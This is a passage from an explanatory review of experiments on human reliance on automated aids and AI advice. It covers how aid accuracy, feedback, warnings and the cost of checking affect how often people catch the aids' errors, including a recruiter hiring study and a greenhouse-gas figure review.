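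In the agree-or-disagree version, some students agreed with the 95% aid very quickly, whatever it suggested, while others took about as long as they did when choosing the answer themselves. Mahoney and Houpt saw no obvious sign of the same split with the 80% aid, although they had not fully analysed those results. High accuracy may therefore reduce error detection by leading more people to stop checking, rather than by making everyone a little less careful. The average detection rate would then describe hardly anyone. For example, if half of a group catches 80% of errors and the other half catches none, the average is 40%.

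In two experiments, participants used an automated snowfall forecast that was 70% or 90% reliable to decide whether a school should close. The forecast's errors came from unpredictable weather in one experiment and from the automation's miscalculations in the other. Higher reliability increased people's trust in the forecast, their dependence on it and the overall accuracy of their decisions. The greater accuracy doesn't show that people caught more errors, because a better forecast should improve decisions even if nobody catches any of its mistakes.

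Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared aids that were 70%, 80% and 90% accurate in a simulated subway security check, with only six people at each level. Participants searched X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items, which appeared in 30% of the images, and the aid labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe". Participants' performance, measured as d′, was about 70% higher than the aid's own with the 70% aid, 41% higher with the 80% aid and only 11% higher with the 90% aid.

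People thus contributed less as the aid improved, but the final result was still best with the 90% aid. Their smaller contribution does not prove that they checked less, since a better aid leaves less to add. In interviews, though, members of the 70% group said they felt compelled to check every "safe" image carefully, while members of the 90% group said they were willing to follow the advice. They all knew their aid's accuracy in advance, so this difference could have arisen before they saw the aid make an error.

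Zhou also tested a more detailed version of the aid, which added the labels "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain classifications. People who had the 90% aid with these labels had the most accurate information in the experiment, but by overriding the aid they did worse than it would have done alone, with a d′ of 1.87 against 2.56.

### Too little reliance on accurate advice

Such losses are common, which complicates the idea that users let a good aid take over. Pharmer and colleagues' summary of research on diagnostic aids reports that people depend on an aid more as its reliability increases, but less than the higher reliability warrants, so they fall further short of the best use of it. Earlier studies had found aided people performing well below the best possible level, and Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, then tested aids that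 were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's ability to discriminate signals. In the experiment with 127 people described earlier, the shortfall was largest with the most reliable aid.

A student who agreed with every suggestion from the 95% aid would have sorted about 95% of the bars correctly. In Mahoney and Houpt's table, the students' average accuracy was below that in all four conditions, and on hard bars it was as low as 86.5%.

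It is easy to underestimate how much people should rely on an aid. Pharmer and colleagues compare the 72% of turn advice that students followed with the aid's 87.5% reliability, as if the two should match. If a person has to choose between two answers and cannot tell good advice from bad, following the aid every time would give the right answer 87.5% of the time. Following it on a random 87.5% of trials, and doing the opposite on the rest, would give the right answer only 78% of the time. People can reasonably depart from the advice only when their own evidence is good enough to justify it.

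Relying on an aid too little limits the loss of detection, because people keep using their own judgement and so catch some of the aid's errors. Imagine a reviewer who gets 80% of yes-or-no cases right without help, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. If she had to either always judge for herself or always follow the aid, she should ignore a 75% aid and follow a 90% one. The share of the aid's errors she catches would then fall from 80% with the first aid to zero with the second. Suppose instead that she judges a random half of the cases herself with the 75% aid and a random 30% with the 90% aid, and accepts the advice on the rest. Her detection rate would then fall from 40% to 24%.

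| Per 1,000 cases | 75% aid | 90% aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's errors | 250 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 100 (40%) | 24 (24%) |
| False corrections | 75 | 54 |
| Remaining errors | 225 | 130 |
| Remaining errors under the better all-or-nothing policy | 200 | 100 |

Her detection rate still falls as the aid improves, but by 16 percentage points rather than 80. With the 90% aid, she catches some errors but also makes 54 false corrections, and she would have ended up with fewer wrong results if she had accepted all of its answers. Real reviewers can do better than either policy by overriding the aid only where their own evidence is strong, which would let them catch some errors while changing fewer right answers.

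Reliance also changes less with accuracy than trust does. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, in which differences in reliability affected trust more than twice as much as they affected how much people depended on the aid. Gegoff and colleagues similarly found that average trust rose from 2.30 on a five-point scale with the 65% aid to 3.14 with the 90% aid, a large difference, while the share of wrong plans that people rejected did not change significantly overall. A survey showing that users trust an improved aid much more is therefore poor evidence that they have stopped catching its errors.

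People tend to rely too little on an aid, but this does not protect everyone from its errors. The students who agreed at once with the 95% accurate aid were an exception. They probably scored better on that task than many classmates who stopped to think, but they would have missed nearly all of the aid's errors.

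## How people form a belief about accuracy

An aid's true accuracy can change how carefully people check its output only if they learn something about it. Ana's program is wrong two and a half times as often as Ben's, but on their first morning, before either has seen a mistake, she has no more reason than he does to open an invoice. People rely on believed accuracy, which is how often they think the aid is right. They can base this belief on what somebody tells them or on the errors they notice, and their general opinion of computers may also influence it.

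### How much a run of outputs reveals

Suppose Ana and Ben find out whether each of their first 20 labels is correct. Ana's 75% program makes five errors on average, and Ben's 90% program makes two. A new user might reasonably take three errors or fewer as the sign of a 90% program. By that rule, Ana has about a 23% chance of mistaking her program for a 90% one, and Ben has about a 13% chance of mistaking his for a 75% one. After 100 labels, with the dividing line between 16 and 17 errors, each chance falls to about 2%.

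This calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that somebody always reveals the right answer. In many jobs, a reviewer learns of an error only by catching it. In the original example, Ana catches 150 errors in 1,000 labels and Ben catches 40. If they counted only those, she would put her program's accuracy at 85% and he would put his at 96%. A reviewer who checks less will find fewer errors and so see even less reason to check.

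Ana and Ben would rank their programs correctly but overrate both. Researchers use "sensitivity" to mean that estimates rise and fall with the true accuracy, and "calibration" to mean that estimates match it. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) describes a test of both that varied how much people had used an aid and how noticeable its errors were. The example shows why both factors could matter. Estimates depend more on chance when people have used an aid only briefly, and errors that nobody notices cannot lower anyone's estimate.

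### Learning from feedback

In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024), Strickland, Farrell and colleagues reanalysed three experiments that Hutchinson and colleagues had run with 260 students at the University of Western Australia. The students used a set of rules to classify vessels on a simulated maritime display into six types. For each vessel, they gave their own answer, saw the automation's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the correct answer and used a slider to rate how likely the automation was to get the next vessel right.

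In the first experiment, the automation was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other over the first 40 vessels, then 75% for both groups over the remaining 80. Nobody told the students about the change. Across the three experiments, average estimates moved slowly towards the true accuracy and did not fully reach it. The most recent recommendation also had a large effect, and people thought less of the automation just after an error.

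Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to each student's estimates, after excluding 20 students who did not seem engaged. The simplest of the successful models was the delta rule, in which a person corrects each estimate by a fixed fraction of the surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the automation was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. The higher α is, the more a single error changes the estimate and the less the estimate reflects earlier outcomes.

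The best-supported model in seven of the eight experimental conditions combined two of these rules. It describes a person who keeps both a slow estimate and a fast one. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, since a large gap suggests that the automation has changed. For the group that started with 90% accuracy, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the average threshold was 31 percentage points. A hypothetical student with those values, who began with both estimates at 90%, would respond to the next three recommendations as follows:

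| | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Estimate the student reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| After one error | 87% | 59% | 87% |
| After a second error | 85% | 38% | 38% |
| After a correct recommendation | 85% | 60% | 85% |

Two errors in a row would more than halve a user's reported estimate of the aid's accuracy, and one correct recommendation would restore most of it. Any two consecutive outputs are both wrong about one time in 16 if the aid is 75% accurate, and about one time in 100 if it is 90% accurate. If people learn in this way, their estimates will drop sharply but briefly far more often with the less accurate aid, even if their long-run estimates of the two aids are similar.

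The slow estimate takes about 23 outputs to move halfway to a new level of accuracy. Someone who had learned that an aid was 90% accurate, and then unknowingly received one that was 75% accurate, would on average still estimate its accuracy at about 79% after 40 outputs. In some conditions, the average slow rate was only 0.01, and at that rate moving halfway takes about 69 outputs.

People differ widely in how they form their estimates of accuracy. For 83% of the students, one model clearly fitted better than the rest, but the best model varied between students. In one condition, the automation's accuracy fell from 90% to 70% for 40 vessels and then recovered. Among students in that condition with a clear best model, 47% were best fitted by a model that involved no learning. The temporary drop apparently had little effect on their estimates, even though it was larger than the gap between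 90% and 75% and they received feedback on every vessel. These students had been told at the start that the automation had been 90% reliable in the past, which may have given them a reason to discount what they saw.

Tan and colleagues found a similar delay in their scratch-inspection experiment. They calculated how far an aid's accuracy would have to fall for a typical participant to have an even chance of having reported a decline. After 40 outputs, the required drop was about 10 percentage points, whether the aid had started at 75% or 90%. After 100 outputs, it was 2.5 points for the 75% aid and 4.6 for the 90% aid. The figure for the 75% aid was lower partly because its users more readily reported declines that had not happened.

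### First impressions

If beliefs change slowly, the first few outputs might have a lasting influence. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, found some evidence of this. They asked 80 people online to judge whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels, with the help of an automated recommendation. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Everyone learned the right answer after each image.

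People who started with the perfect aid reported more trust throughout, and neither group's trust changed significantly as accuracy rose or fell. By the end, both aids had been right on 75% of the images overall, but the group whose aid had fallen to chance accuracy still reported more trust than the other group. But the statistical test seems to treat each person's six blocks of images as separate observations, which would make the difference between the groups look more certain than it is.

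These results are hard to reconcile with the vessel experiments, in which people's average estimates followed the aid's accuracy. The studies asked different questions, which may explain part of the difference. Holland and Neyedli asked people how much they agreed that they could trust the system, whereas Hutchinson and colleagues asked for the probability that the next recommendation would be right. Someone might lower their estimate of that probability and still consider the aid trustworthy enough to use. Participants' own accuracy also followed the aid's more closely in the group that started with the perfect aid, which Holland and Neyedli took as a sign of heavier reliance. They did not report how many of the aid's errors people caught.

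Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, directly measured how often people caught errors, and used a much larger sample. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through an online platform to review greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables of emissions. Each table came with a value for a particular year and type of emission, "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the values themselves, which let them choose where the errors fell.

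The first three of ten suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Everyone then saw the same seven suggestions, four wrong and three correct, and the researchers measured performance only on those. The early suggestions made no significant difference. People who had started with three errors were about as accurate as the others, rejected about as many suggestions and missed about the same share of errors. They rejected slightly more of the correct suggestions, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

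With so many participants, a large effect would almost certainly have shown up. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI that three examples could not change, or may have judged each suggestion separately. The early errors might also have taught people little because participants do not appear to have received feedback on their answers, so an early error could lower their opinion of the AI only if they spotted it. Overall, they caught 82% of mistyped or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emission type, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

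The later suggestions would also have blurred the contrast. More than half of them were wrong in both groups, so anyone who checked them would soon have had reason to distrust the AI, however well it had started. Over all ten tables, it was right 60% of the time for one group and 30% for the other. The experiment is good evidence that three early errors do not leave a strong impression that lasts when most later suggestions are also wrong. It is weaker evidence about what happens when an aid starts well and is then right nine times in ten. In an earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues, which Beck and colleagues cite, people relied on a system more and made more errors when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

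### Effort and attitudes in the emissions experiment

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Some participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while others also had to enter the correct value. Those who had to enter a value missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions.

In their abstract, Beck and colleagues present the extra work as harmful because it made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. But it did not make their judgements less accurate overall. Before any adjustment, people who had to supply corrections judged 68% of the suggestions correctly, against 66% for the others. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age, sex and attitudes to AI. Extra effort can therefore lower the detection rate without worsening the final judgements. A low detection rate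 also does not prove that people believe the aid is highly accurate, because a person may suspect an error and decide that rejecting it is too much trouble.

Some participants could also earn a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but offering it had no meaningful effect. They may already have been doing their best, or they may have thought the bonus was too small or too hard to win.

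People's general opinion of AI mattered more. About a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical half missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, but they could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in some other way that made them better reviewers.

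The mix of right and wrong suggestions also favoured sceptics. Someone who rejected all seven of the later suggestions would have judged 57% of them correctly, while someone who accepted them all would have scored 43%. An aid that is 90% accurate gives nine right outputs for every wrong one. If a sceptic caught an extra 10% of its errors, rejecting just over 1% more of its right outputs would cancel the gain. Scepticism might therefore improve people's accuracy with a poor aid but reduce it with a good one.

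### What people are told

When people learn an aid's accuracy from experience, the effect of their belief is hard to separate from the effect of practice, because a person who has seen more errors has also had more practice finding them. Instructions avoid this problem because researchers can describe the same aid in different ways.

*Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) used a simulation of air traffic control in which an aid detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft but missed one. The researchers used instructions to set how reliable participants expected the aid to be, and timed the failure for when that expectation was either high or low. Participants were better at detecting the failure when they expected low reliability. They had seen no earlier failures, so the instructions must account for the difference. Experience still affected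 their trust, which grew as the aid kept working without a failure.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested different descriptions of an AI in a simulated medical task. In their first experiment, 175 university students classified tissue samples as positive or negative for a fictitious disease, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells and right on the other 50, which made it about 83% accurate.

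The researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and another that 80% were correct. They told a third group nothing about the AI's accuracy. The table shows how often students went against the AI's wrong advice, and how often they went against its correct advice on the equally difficult samples with 60% dark cells. The last column shows how often students estimated, after the task, that the AI had been wrong.

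| What students heard | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected, equally difficult samples | Estimated share of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% … wrong" | 87% | 7% | 27% |
| "80% … correct" | 80% | 6% | 35% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 71% | 5% | 22% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error protected people more than emphasising accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the two groups did not differ significantly. Only the "20% wrong" group and the group told nothing differed significantly, and only in the second half of the samples with wrong advice. By then, the students told nothing were following the AI's errors more often, while the "20% wrong" group remained about as cautious as before. In earlier work that Vicente and Matute describe, Kim and Song also found that people accepted less advice when told either figure than when told neither,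 and that it made no difference which figure they heard.

The students' estimates of the AI's accuracy did not match how well they caught its errors. Those told it was "80% correct" thought it had been wrong most often, yet they caught fewer errors than the "20% wrong" group. The uninformed students gave the most accurate estimate and caught the fewest errors. The students gave their estimates only at the end, so they may have believed something different while they were working. Even so, a person can evidently have a fair idea of how often an aid is wrong and still fail to act on it when an error appears.

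A warning without any figures had a clearer effect. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, 198 people did a similar task. All of them read that AI can reduce human error, and half also read a warning that AI is not infallible and can make biased or wrong recommendations. The warned group rejected about 83% of the AI's wrong advice, while the other group rejected about 70%. Both groups rejected about 6% of the right advice on equally difficult samples, so the warning did not make people reject advice indiscriminately. In a third experiment, however, people who received the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

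The warning did not significantly change how often people thought the AI had been wrong. Among those who noticed any errors, the average estimate was 24% with the warning and 21% without it. People who read the warning may have compared each recommendation with the sample more carefully, or been more willing to overrule the AI when the two disagreed. Vicente and Matute did not measure where people looked, so either explanation is possible.

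### Whether expecting errors is enough

The air traffic control and medical experiments support the claim that expecting more errors can cause people to catch a larger share of them, even when the aid is unchanged. The aid made no more errors for people who expected more, and the errors themselves were no easier to spot. In the medical experiments, people who received the warning also had no more practice in finding errors. Belief alone can therefore produce part of the pattern researchers see when comparing more and less accurate aids.

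In the mission-planning experiment, Gegoff and colleagues told people using the 65% accurate aid that it was "only reasonably reliable" and that errors might be relatively common. They told people using the 90% accurate aid that it was highly reliable but might occasionally be wrong. Any difference between the groups could therefore have come from the instructions, the errors people saw during the task, or both. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving half of each group the other group's instructions.

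The size of the effect at 75% and 90% is still uncertain. Vicente and Matute compared a warning with no warning, which may be a sharper contrast than one between two accuracy figures. When they did give figures, changing "80% correct" to "20% wrong" had no reliable effect, but both phrases describe the same accuracy, unlike 75% and 90%. If expectations do respond to such figures, a company that announced an upgrade from 75% to 90% could lower its reviewers' detection rate before they saw any of the new version's output. If it didn't announce the upgrade, the drop would come more slowly, as reviewers noticed that they were finding fewer mistakes.

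## How much checking an accurate aid seems to deserve

A reviewer who hears that an aid has improved may check less just because each check is now less likely to find an error. Checking takes time, and if errors are rare enough, that time is worth more than preventing them, so checking less need not involve laziness or a false belief.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making if the loss it is likely to prevent is larger than its cost:

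(1 − r) × q × L > c

The reviewer believes the aid has accuracy r, so 1 − r is their estimate of the chance that an output is wrong. The chance that checking a wrong output reveals the error is q. L is the loss from a missed error, and c is the time and effort a check takes.

Suppose a wrong invoice label causes ten minutes of extra work later, and a check takes 1.2 minutes and reveals 80% of errors. Ana correctly believes that her labeling program is 75% accurate, so a check saves her 0.25 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.0 minutes on average, which is more than the 1.2 minutes it takes. Ben correctly believes that his program is 90% accurate. A check would save him only 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 minutes on average, so he should accept the label without checking.

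Ana and Ben are equally able and have the same goal, but if they apply the rule to every label, Ana catches 80% of her program's errors and Ben catches none. The table also shows what would happen if Ben ignored the rule.

| Per 1,000 invoices | Ana checks all | Ben checks none | Ben checks all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 200 | 0 | 80 |
| Remaining errors | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| Minutes spent checking | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
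| Minutes lost to remaining errors | 500 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Total minutes | 1,700 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

Ben has twice as many wrong invoices as Ana but spends 700 fewer minutes on the whole job. He could get down to 20 wrong invoices by checking everything, but that would take 400 minutes more than it saved.

With these numbers, a check saves as much time as it takes when the believed accuracy is 85%. At 84% a check saves 1.28 minutes and is worth making, but at 86% it saves only 1.12 minutes and is not. An improvement of two percentage points could therefore end checking altogether, and so could a mistaken belief that the aid is that accurate. Ana's estimate of 85%, based only on the errors she caught in the original example, would give her no reason to prefer checking over not checking.

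Real groups of reviewers are unlikely to change so abruptly, because people differ in how quickly they check and how much they mind an error. More of them would stop checking as the aid's accuracy rises. This would fit Mahoney and Houpt's finding that only some students with the 95% aid agreed with it almost at once.

A larger loss makes checking worthwhile again. If Ben lost 20 minutes to a wrong label instead of ten, a check would save him 1.6 minutes on average, and he should resume checking. At 90% accuracy, the loss has to exceed 15 minutes for checking to be worthwhile, and at 99% it has to exceed 150. Reviewers respond to the loss as they see it. If Ben's employer pays for wrong invoices but judges Ben by his speed, he may stop checking long before the employer would want him to. Extra work, such as the corrections that some people had to enter in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment,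 can also discourage him from checking.

The rule can favor checking some of an aid's outputs and not others. Suppose Ben can tell that 200 of his 1,000 labels are doubtful, and that 30% of those are wrong, compared with 5% of the rest. A check saves 2.4 minutes on a doubtful label and 0.4 on any other. By checking only the doubtful labels, he would catch 48 of the 100 errors and reduce his total to 760 minutes, less than if he checked everything or nothing.

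The formula leaves out the false corrections that checking can cause, which make checking less worthwhile. It also leaves out that a reviewer who never checks will not notice if the aid gets worse, so some checks that are not worth making just to catch errors may still be worth making to keep r up to date.

### Missing failures while monitoring well

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used similar reasoning to criticise research on complacency. If a source of information is highly reliable, the best strategy may be to look at it only rarely. Someone who does this will miss some failures, so missed failures do not by themselves prove complacency.

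In the simulated cockpit from the 1993 study, the 87.5% computer missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, and each lasted ten seconds. A participant who glanced at the gauges at a random moment therefore had a one in 30 chance of finding one. With the 56.25% computer, which missed seven, the chance was about one in nine. If a missed malfunction was 20 times as bad as the interruption caused by a glance, an ideal monitor would keep looking at the gauges with the less reliable computer. With the more reliable one, it would not look at all and so would detect none of the malfunctions the computer missed.

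Researchers can answer this objection by stating how much monitoring would have been best and showing that people did less. Merritt and colleagues' definition requires such a standard, but to apply it an experimenter has to measure checking directly and put a value on errors and on time. The instructions in the 1993 study are not enough to determine how often participants should have checked the gauges.

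In some experiments the best amount of checking is clear enough without exact values. About 6% of the instructions from Skitka's aid were wrong, and a look at the instruments would almost always reveal the error (q was close to 1). Checking was therefore worthwhile unless the effort of a glance outweighed 6% of the loss from a wrong action. That seems very unlikely, except for participants who cared little about getting the events right. Those who followed the aid all six times the instruments contradicted it probably checked too little by any reasonable standard.

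The 1993 results also give some reason to doubt that people were following an optimal rule. A glance was three and a half times as likely to find a failure when the computer was 56.25% reliable as when it was 87.5% reliable, yet detection rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. But the groups were very small, and participants had to work out the computer's reliability for themselves.

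### Dell'Acqua's model of effort

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, develops the same idea into a formal model of a recruiter who gets advice from an AI. Each candidate is either suitable or unsuitable. The AI produces a signal s between 0 and 1, which tends to be higher for suitable candidates. The AI's precision is a number a ≥ 1. The signal carries no information when a = 1 and becomes perfectly informative as a approaches infinity.

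If half of all candidates are suitable, the odds that a candidate with signal s is suitable are:

(s / (1 − s))^(a − 1)

For example, a signal of 0.9 means a probability of 90% at a = 2 and 99.4% at a = 3.32. A more precise AI therefore leaves the recruiter with less doubt about most candidates.

The recruiter can either act on this probability or make an effort that costs C and always reveals the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The recruiter makes the effort only when the chance of a mistake exceeds C, which happens when the probability that the candidate is suitable lies between C and 1 − C. This is the checking rule with q and L both equal to 1.

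The following figures are calculated from the model, assuming that half of the candidates are suitable and C = 0.1. The AI's accuracy is how often it would be right if the recruiter always chose the likelier answer.

| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter examines | AI's errors caught | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 80% | 96% | 99.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 89% | 98.4% |
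| 90% | 32% | 85% | 98.5% |
| 99% | 3% | 76% | 99.8% |

As the AI improves, the recruiter catches a steadily smaller share of its errors, while final accuracy first falls and then recovers in what Dell'Acqua calls a U-shape. With a worthless AI, the recruiter has to examine every candidate, and a perfect AI makes no mistakes. Accuracy dips in between because the recruiter accepts advice that is probably, but not certainly, right.

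Whether a 75% AI leads to better decisions than a 90% one depends on how burdensome effort is, which the model represents as C. If C is 0.2 instead of 0.1, final accuracy is higher with the 90% AI (96.8%) than with the 75% one (96.0%). Even at C = 0.1, the recruiter in the model is better off with the 90% AI, because the combined loss from effort and mistakes is about 0.05 per candidate, compared with 0.09 with the 75% AI. The 75% AI is preferable only to someone who cares about the decisions and does not count the recruiter's effort.

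The results depend heavily on the assumption that effort always reveals the right answer, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is unrealistic. He says that if effort only improved accuracy, the U would become a J, and a worthless AI would no longer lead to perfect results. In his model, people who underestimate an AI also make better decisions, because they examine more cases. He points out that this holds only if examining a case can never make the decision worse.

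### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested the model in the hiring experiment that Collins discusses. He hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelancing platform. All had at least a year's experience, and 89% were based in the United States. They charged an average of $40.25 an hour, and Dell'Acqua paid each for an hour's work plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Each recruiter read 44 résumés for a software engineering job and decided which candidates to call for an interview. They were told to consider only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the résumés from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew which candidates were above the required level. Recruiters clicked buttons to reveal parts of a résumé, and the website recorded their clicks and how long they took.

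Dell'Acqua randomly assigned about 45 recruiters to each of four conditions: no AI, or an AI that was about 75%, 85% or more than 99% accurate. The recruiters assessed the first four résumés without an AI and the next eight under their assigned condition. They learned after each of these whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 résumés, on which they got no feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 people who had failed an attention check, which left 162.

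Everyone with an AI knew its accuracy from the instructions. The instructions described the 75% AI as "performing well", with "some mistakes for candidates that were close calls", and the 85% AI as "performing very well", with only "a few mistakes" of that kind. They described the most accurate AI's recommendations as "almost always correct".

The table shows the adjusted results for the 32 résumés, with standard errors in brackets. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

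| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Over 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Difference from no AI | | +10.0 (2.8) | −1.4 (1.7) | −1.4 (1.7) |
| Agreement with the AI | | 53% (1.4) | 74% (0.8) | 85% (1.5) |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Difference from no AI, in points | | +3.1 (1.5) | +2.1 (1.4) | +12.5 (1.8) |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 85% AI spent nearly 40% less time on each résumé than those with the 75% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But they took about as long as recruiters who had no AI, so the difference comes mainly from the 75% AI slowing people down. This may be because comparing one's own view with doubtful advice takes longer than forming a view alone.

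Recruiters gathered little more information in the extra time. Those with no AI clicked 8.1 times per résumé. Those with the 75% AI clicked about 0.5 times more than those with the 85% AI, but the difference was not significant. They may have thought harder about the same facts. Measuring checking by the number of sections opened would have shown little difference between the groups.

The evidence on final accuracy is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI made correct decisions one percentage point more often than those with the 85%-accurate AI, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.52). Judging from that p-value, the results are compatible with the 75% group being anywhere from 4 points more accurate to 2 points less accurate.

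Dell'Acqua also had recruiters rate their confidence in each decision. He combined these ratings with correctness on a scale from 1 (completely confident and always wrong) to 10 (completely confident and always right). He states that he registered both measures in advance. The 75% group scored about 7.4 and the 85% group about 7.2. The p-value for the difference was 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustment for experience and initial accuracy. The 75% group may have been more confident when they were right, or less confident when they were wrong, without making noticeably more correct decisions.

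Recruiters with the 75% AI and recruiters without an AI both improved slightly, at about the same rate. The lead of those with the AI was 3.3 points on the first 16 scored résumés and 3.1 points on the last 16. The abstract says that recruiters learned to work with the 75% AI, but practice with the résumés would explain their improvement equally well. The abstract also says that the benefit of this AI came from more experienced recruiters. The estimated benefit is larger for them, but the estimates are imprecise.

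Dell'Acqua does not report how many of the AI's errors recruiters caught, but one can estimate it. There were only two possible decisions, so whenever a recruiter and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Recruiters disagreed with the 75%-accurate AI on 47% of résumés and were correct about as often as the AI overall, so they must have been right in about half of those disagreements. They therefore caught about 95% of the AI's errors and rejected 31% of its right recommendations. By the same calculation, recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI caught 52% of its errors and rejected 22% of its right recommendations.

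A fall from 95% to 52% would be by far the strongest support for the claim in any experiment described so far, but the 95% is hard to believe. Recruiters without an AI got only 72% of their decisions right. If the 75% group had ignored the AI entirely, and their errors were unrelated to its errors, they would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time by chance. The reported agreement is only 53%. Either they and the AI made errors on quite different candidates, or one of the published figures does not measure what it appears to. The figures for the most accurate AI are consistent with each other. Agreement with an AI that is almost always right should nearly equal the recruiters' own accuracy, and both were about 85%.

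The two AIs also made different errors. Dell'Acqua took the algorithms from an earlier experiment in which about 400 software engineers had tried to predict the mathematics scores. The 85% AI came from the best algorithm and the 75% AI from two average ones, so the better AI's errors may have been harder to spot.

Collins described the study as unpublished in December 2024, and it is unclear whether a journal has published it since. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an undated summary for business readers, still cites the 2022 working paper. It calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the time recruiters spent but not for the accuracy of their decisions.

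### Would the recruiters have done better by following the AI?

Collins argues that the experiment points to a different problem. The 85% AI would have made 85% correct decisions without any help, but recruiters who worked with it managed only 74.4%. Those with the 75% AI did about as well as it would have done alone. He concludes that for simple prediction tasks like this one, it would be better to remove the recruiters than to keep them alert. (At one point he gives 85% as what the recruiters with the "bad AI" would have achieved by doing nothing. That figure belongs to the other group.)

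The paper's numbers support his main point. Out of 1,000 résumés, the 85% accurate AI would have got 150 wrong by itself, and recruiters using it got 256 wrong. Recruiters with the most accurate AI knew that it was right more than 99% of the time, but they still made the wrong decision on about 15% of résumés. They would have made almost no mistakes if they had accepted whatever the AI recommended.

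Collins could not tell whether the AI would also have outscored the recruiters on the confidence scale, but this can be worked out from Dell'Acqua's description of the scale. A recruiter who always followed the 85% AI and always claimed complete confidence would have scored about 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 1 = 8.65. The same policy with the 75% AI would have scored 7.75. Both are higher than the 7.2 and 7.4 that the recruiters achieved.

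This also shows why Dell'Acqua's model fits his experiment poorly. In the model, a recruiter who makes an effort can always find the right answer. The real recruiters had to judge mathematical ability from facts such as a candidate's education, which could not guarantee a right answer however long they spent. Without an AI, they were right 72% of the time. In terms of the checking rule, q was low and false corrections were common, so examining a résumé carefully may not have been worth much even with the 75% AI.

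Someone who always follows an AI catches none of its errors, so Collins's argument is about the final result and doesn't settle how accuracy affects detection. The argument also depends on the employer knowing how accurate the AI is. Dell'Acqua wants people to stay involved partly because applicants can tailor their résumés to get past an algorithm, and an AI that was 85% accurate on past candidates might do worse on candidates who had learned to exploit it. Nobody in the experiment was trying to deceive the AI, so the experiment could not show whether recruiters would have noticed such attempts.

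Collins also questions what caused the differences. The instructions varied in how much they praised the AI as well as in the accuracy they stated, so he suggests repeating the experiment with the descriptions mixed, for example by giving the 85% AI the less enthusiastic wording. He guesses that the wording mattered more than the numbers. He expects the difference in accuracy to disappear in a replication but thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to hold up.

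### Less effort on confident predictions

A larger experiment avoids the problem of different descriptions by using one AI whose confidence varies from case to case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked people in the United States to judge whether factual statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About two-thirds of the statements were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each one was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true.

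The AI is confident, in this sense, when its probability is close to 0% or 100%. In the checking rule, a statement rated 95% has r = 0.95 and one rated 50% has r = 0.5. Participants could look for evidence online, and each statement came with a link to a Google search. They received 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance to win $20 that also depended on accuracy. Ignoring the lottery, a search certain to find the truth would raise the expected bonus by 17.5 cents for a statement rated 50%, but by less than 2 cents for one rated 95%.

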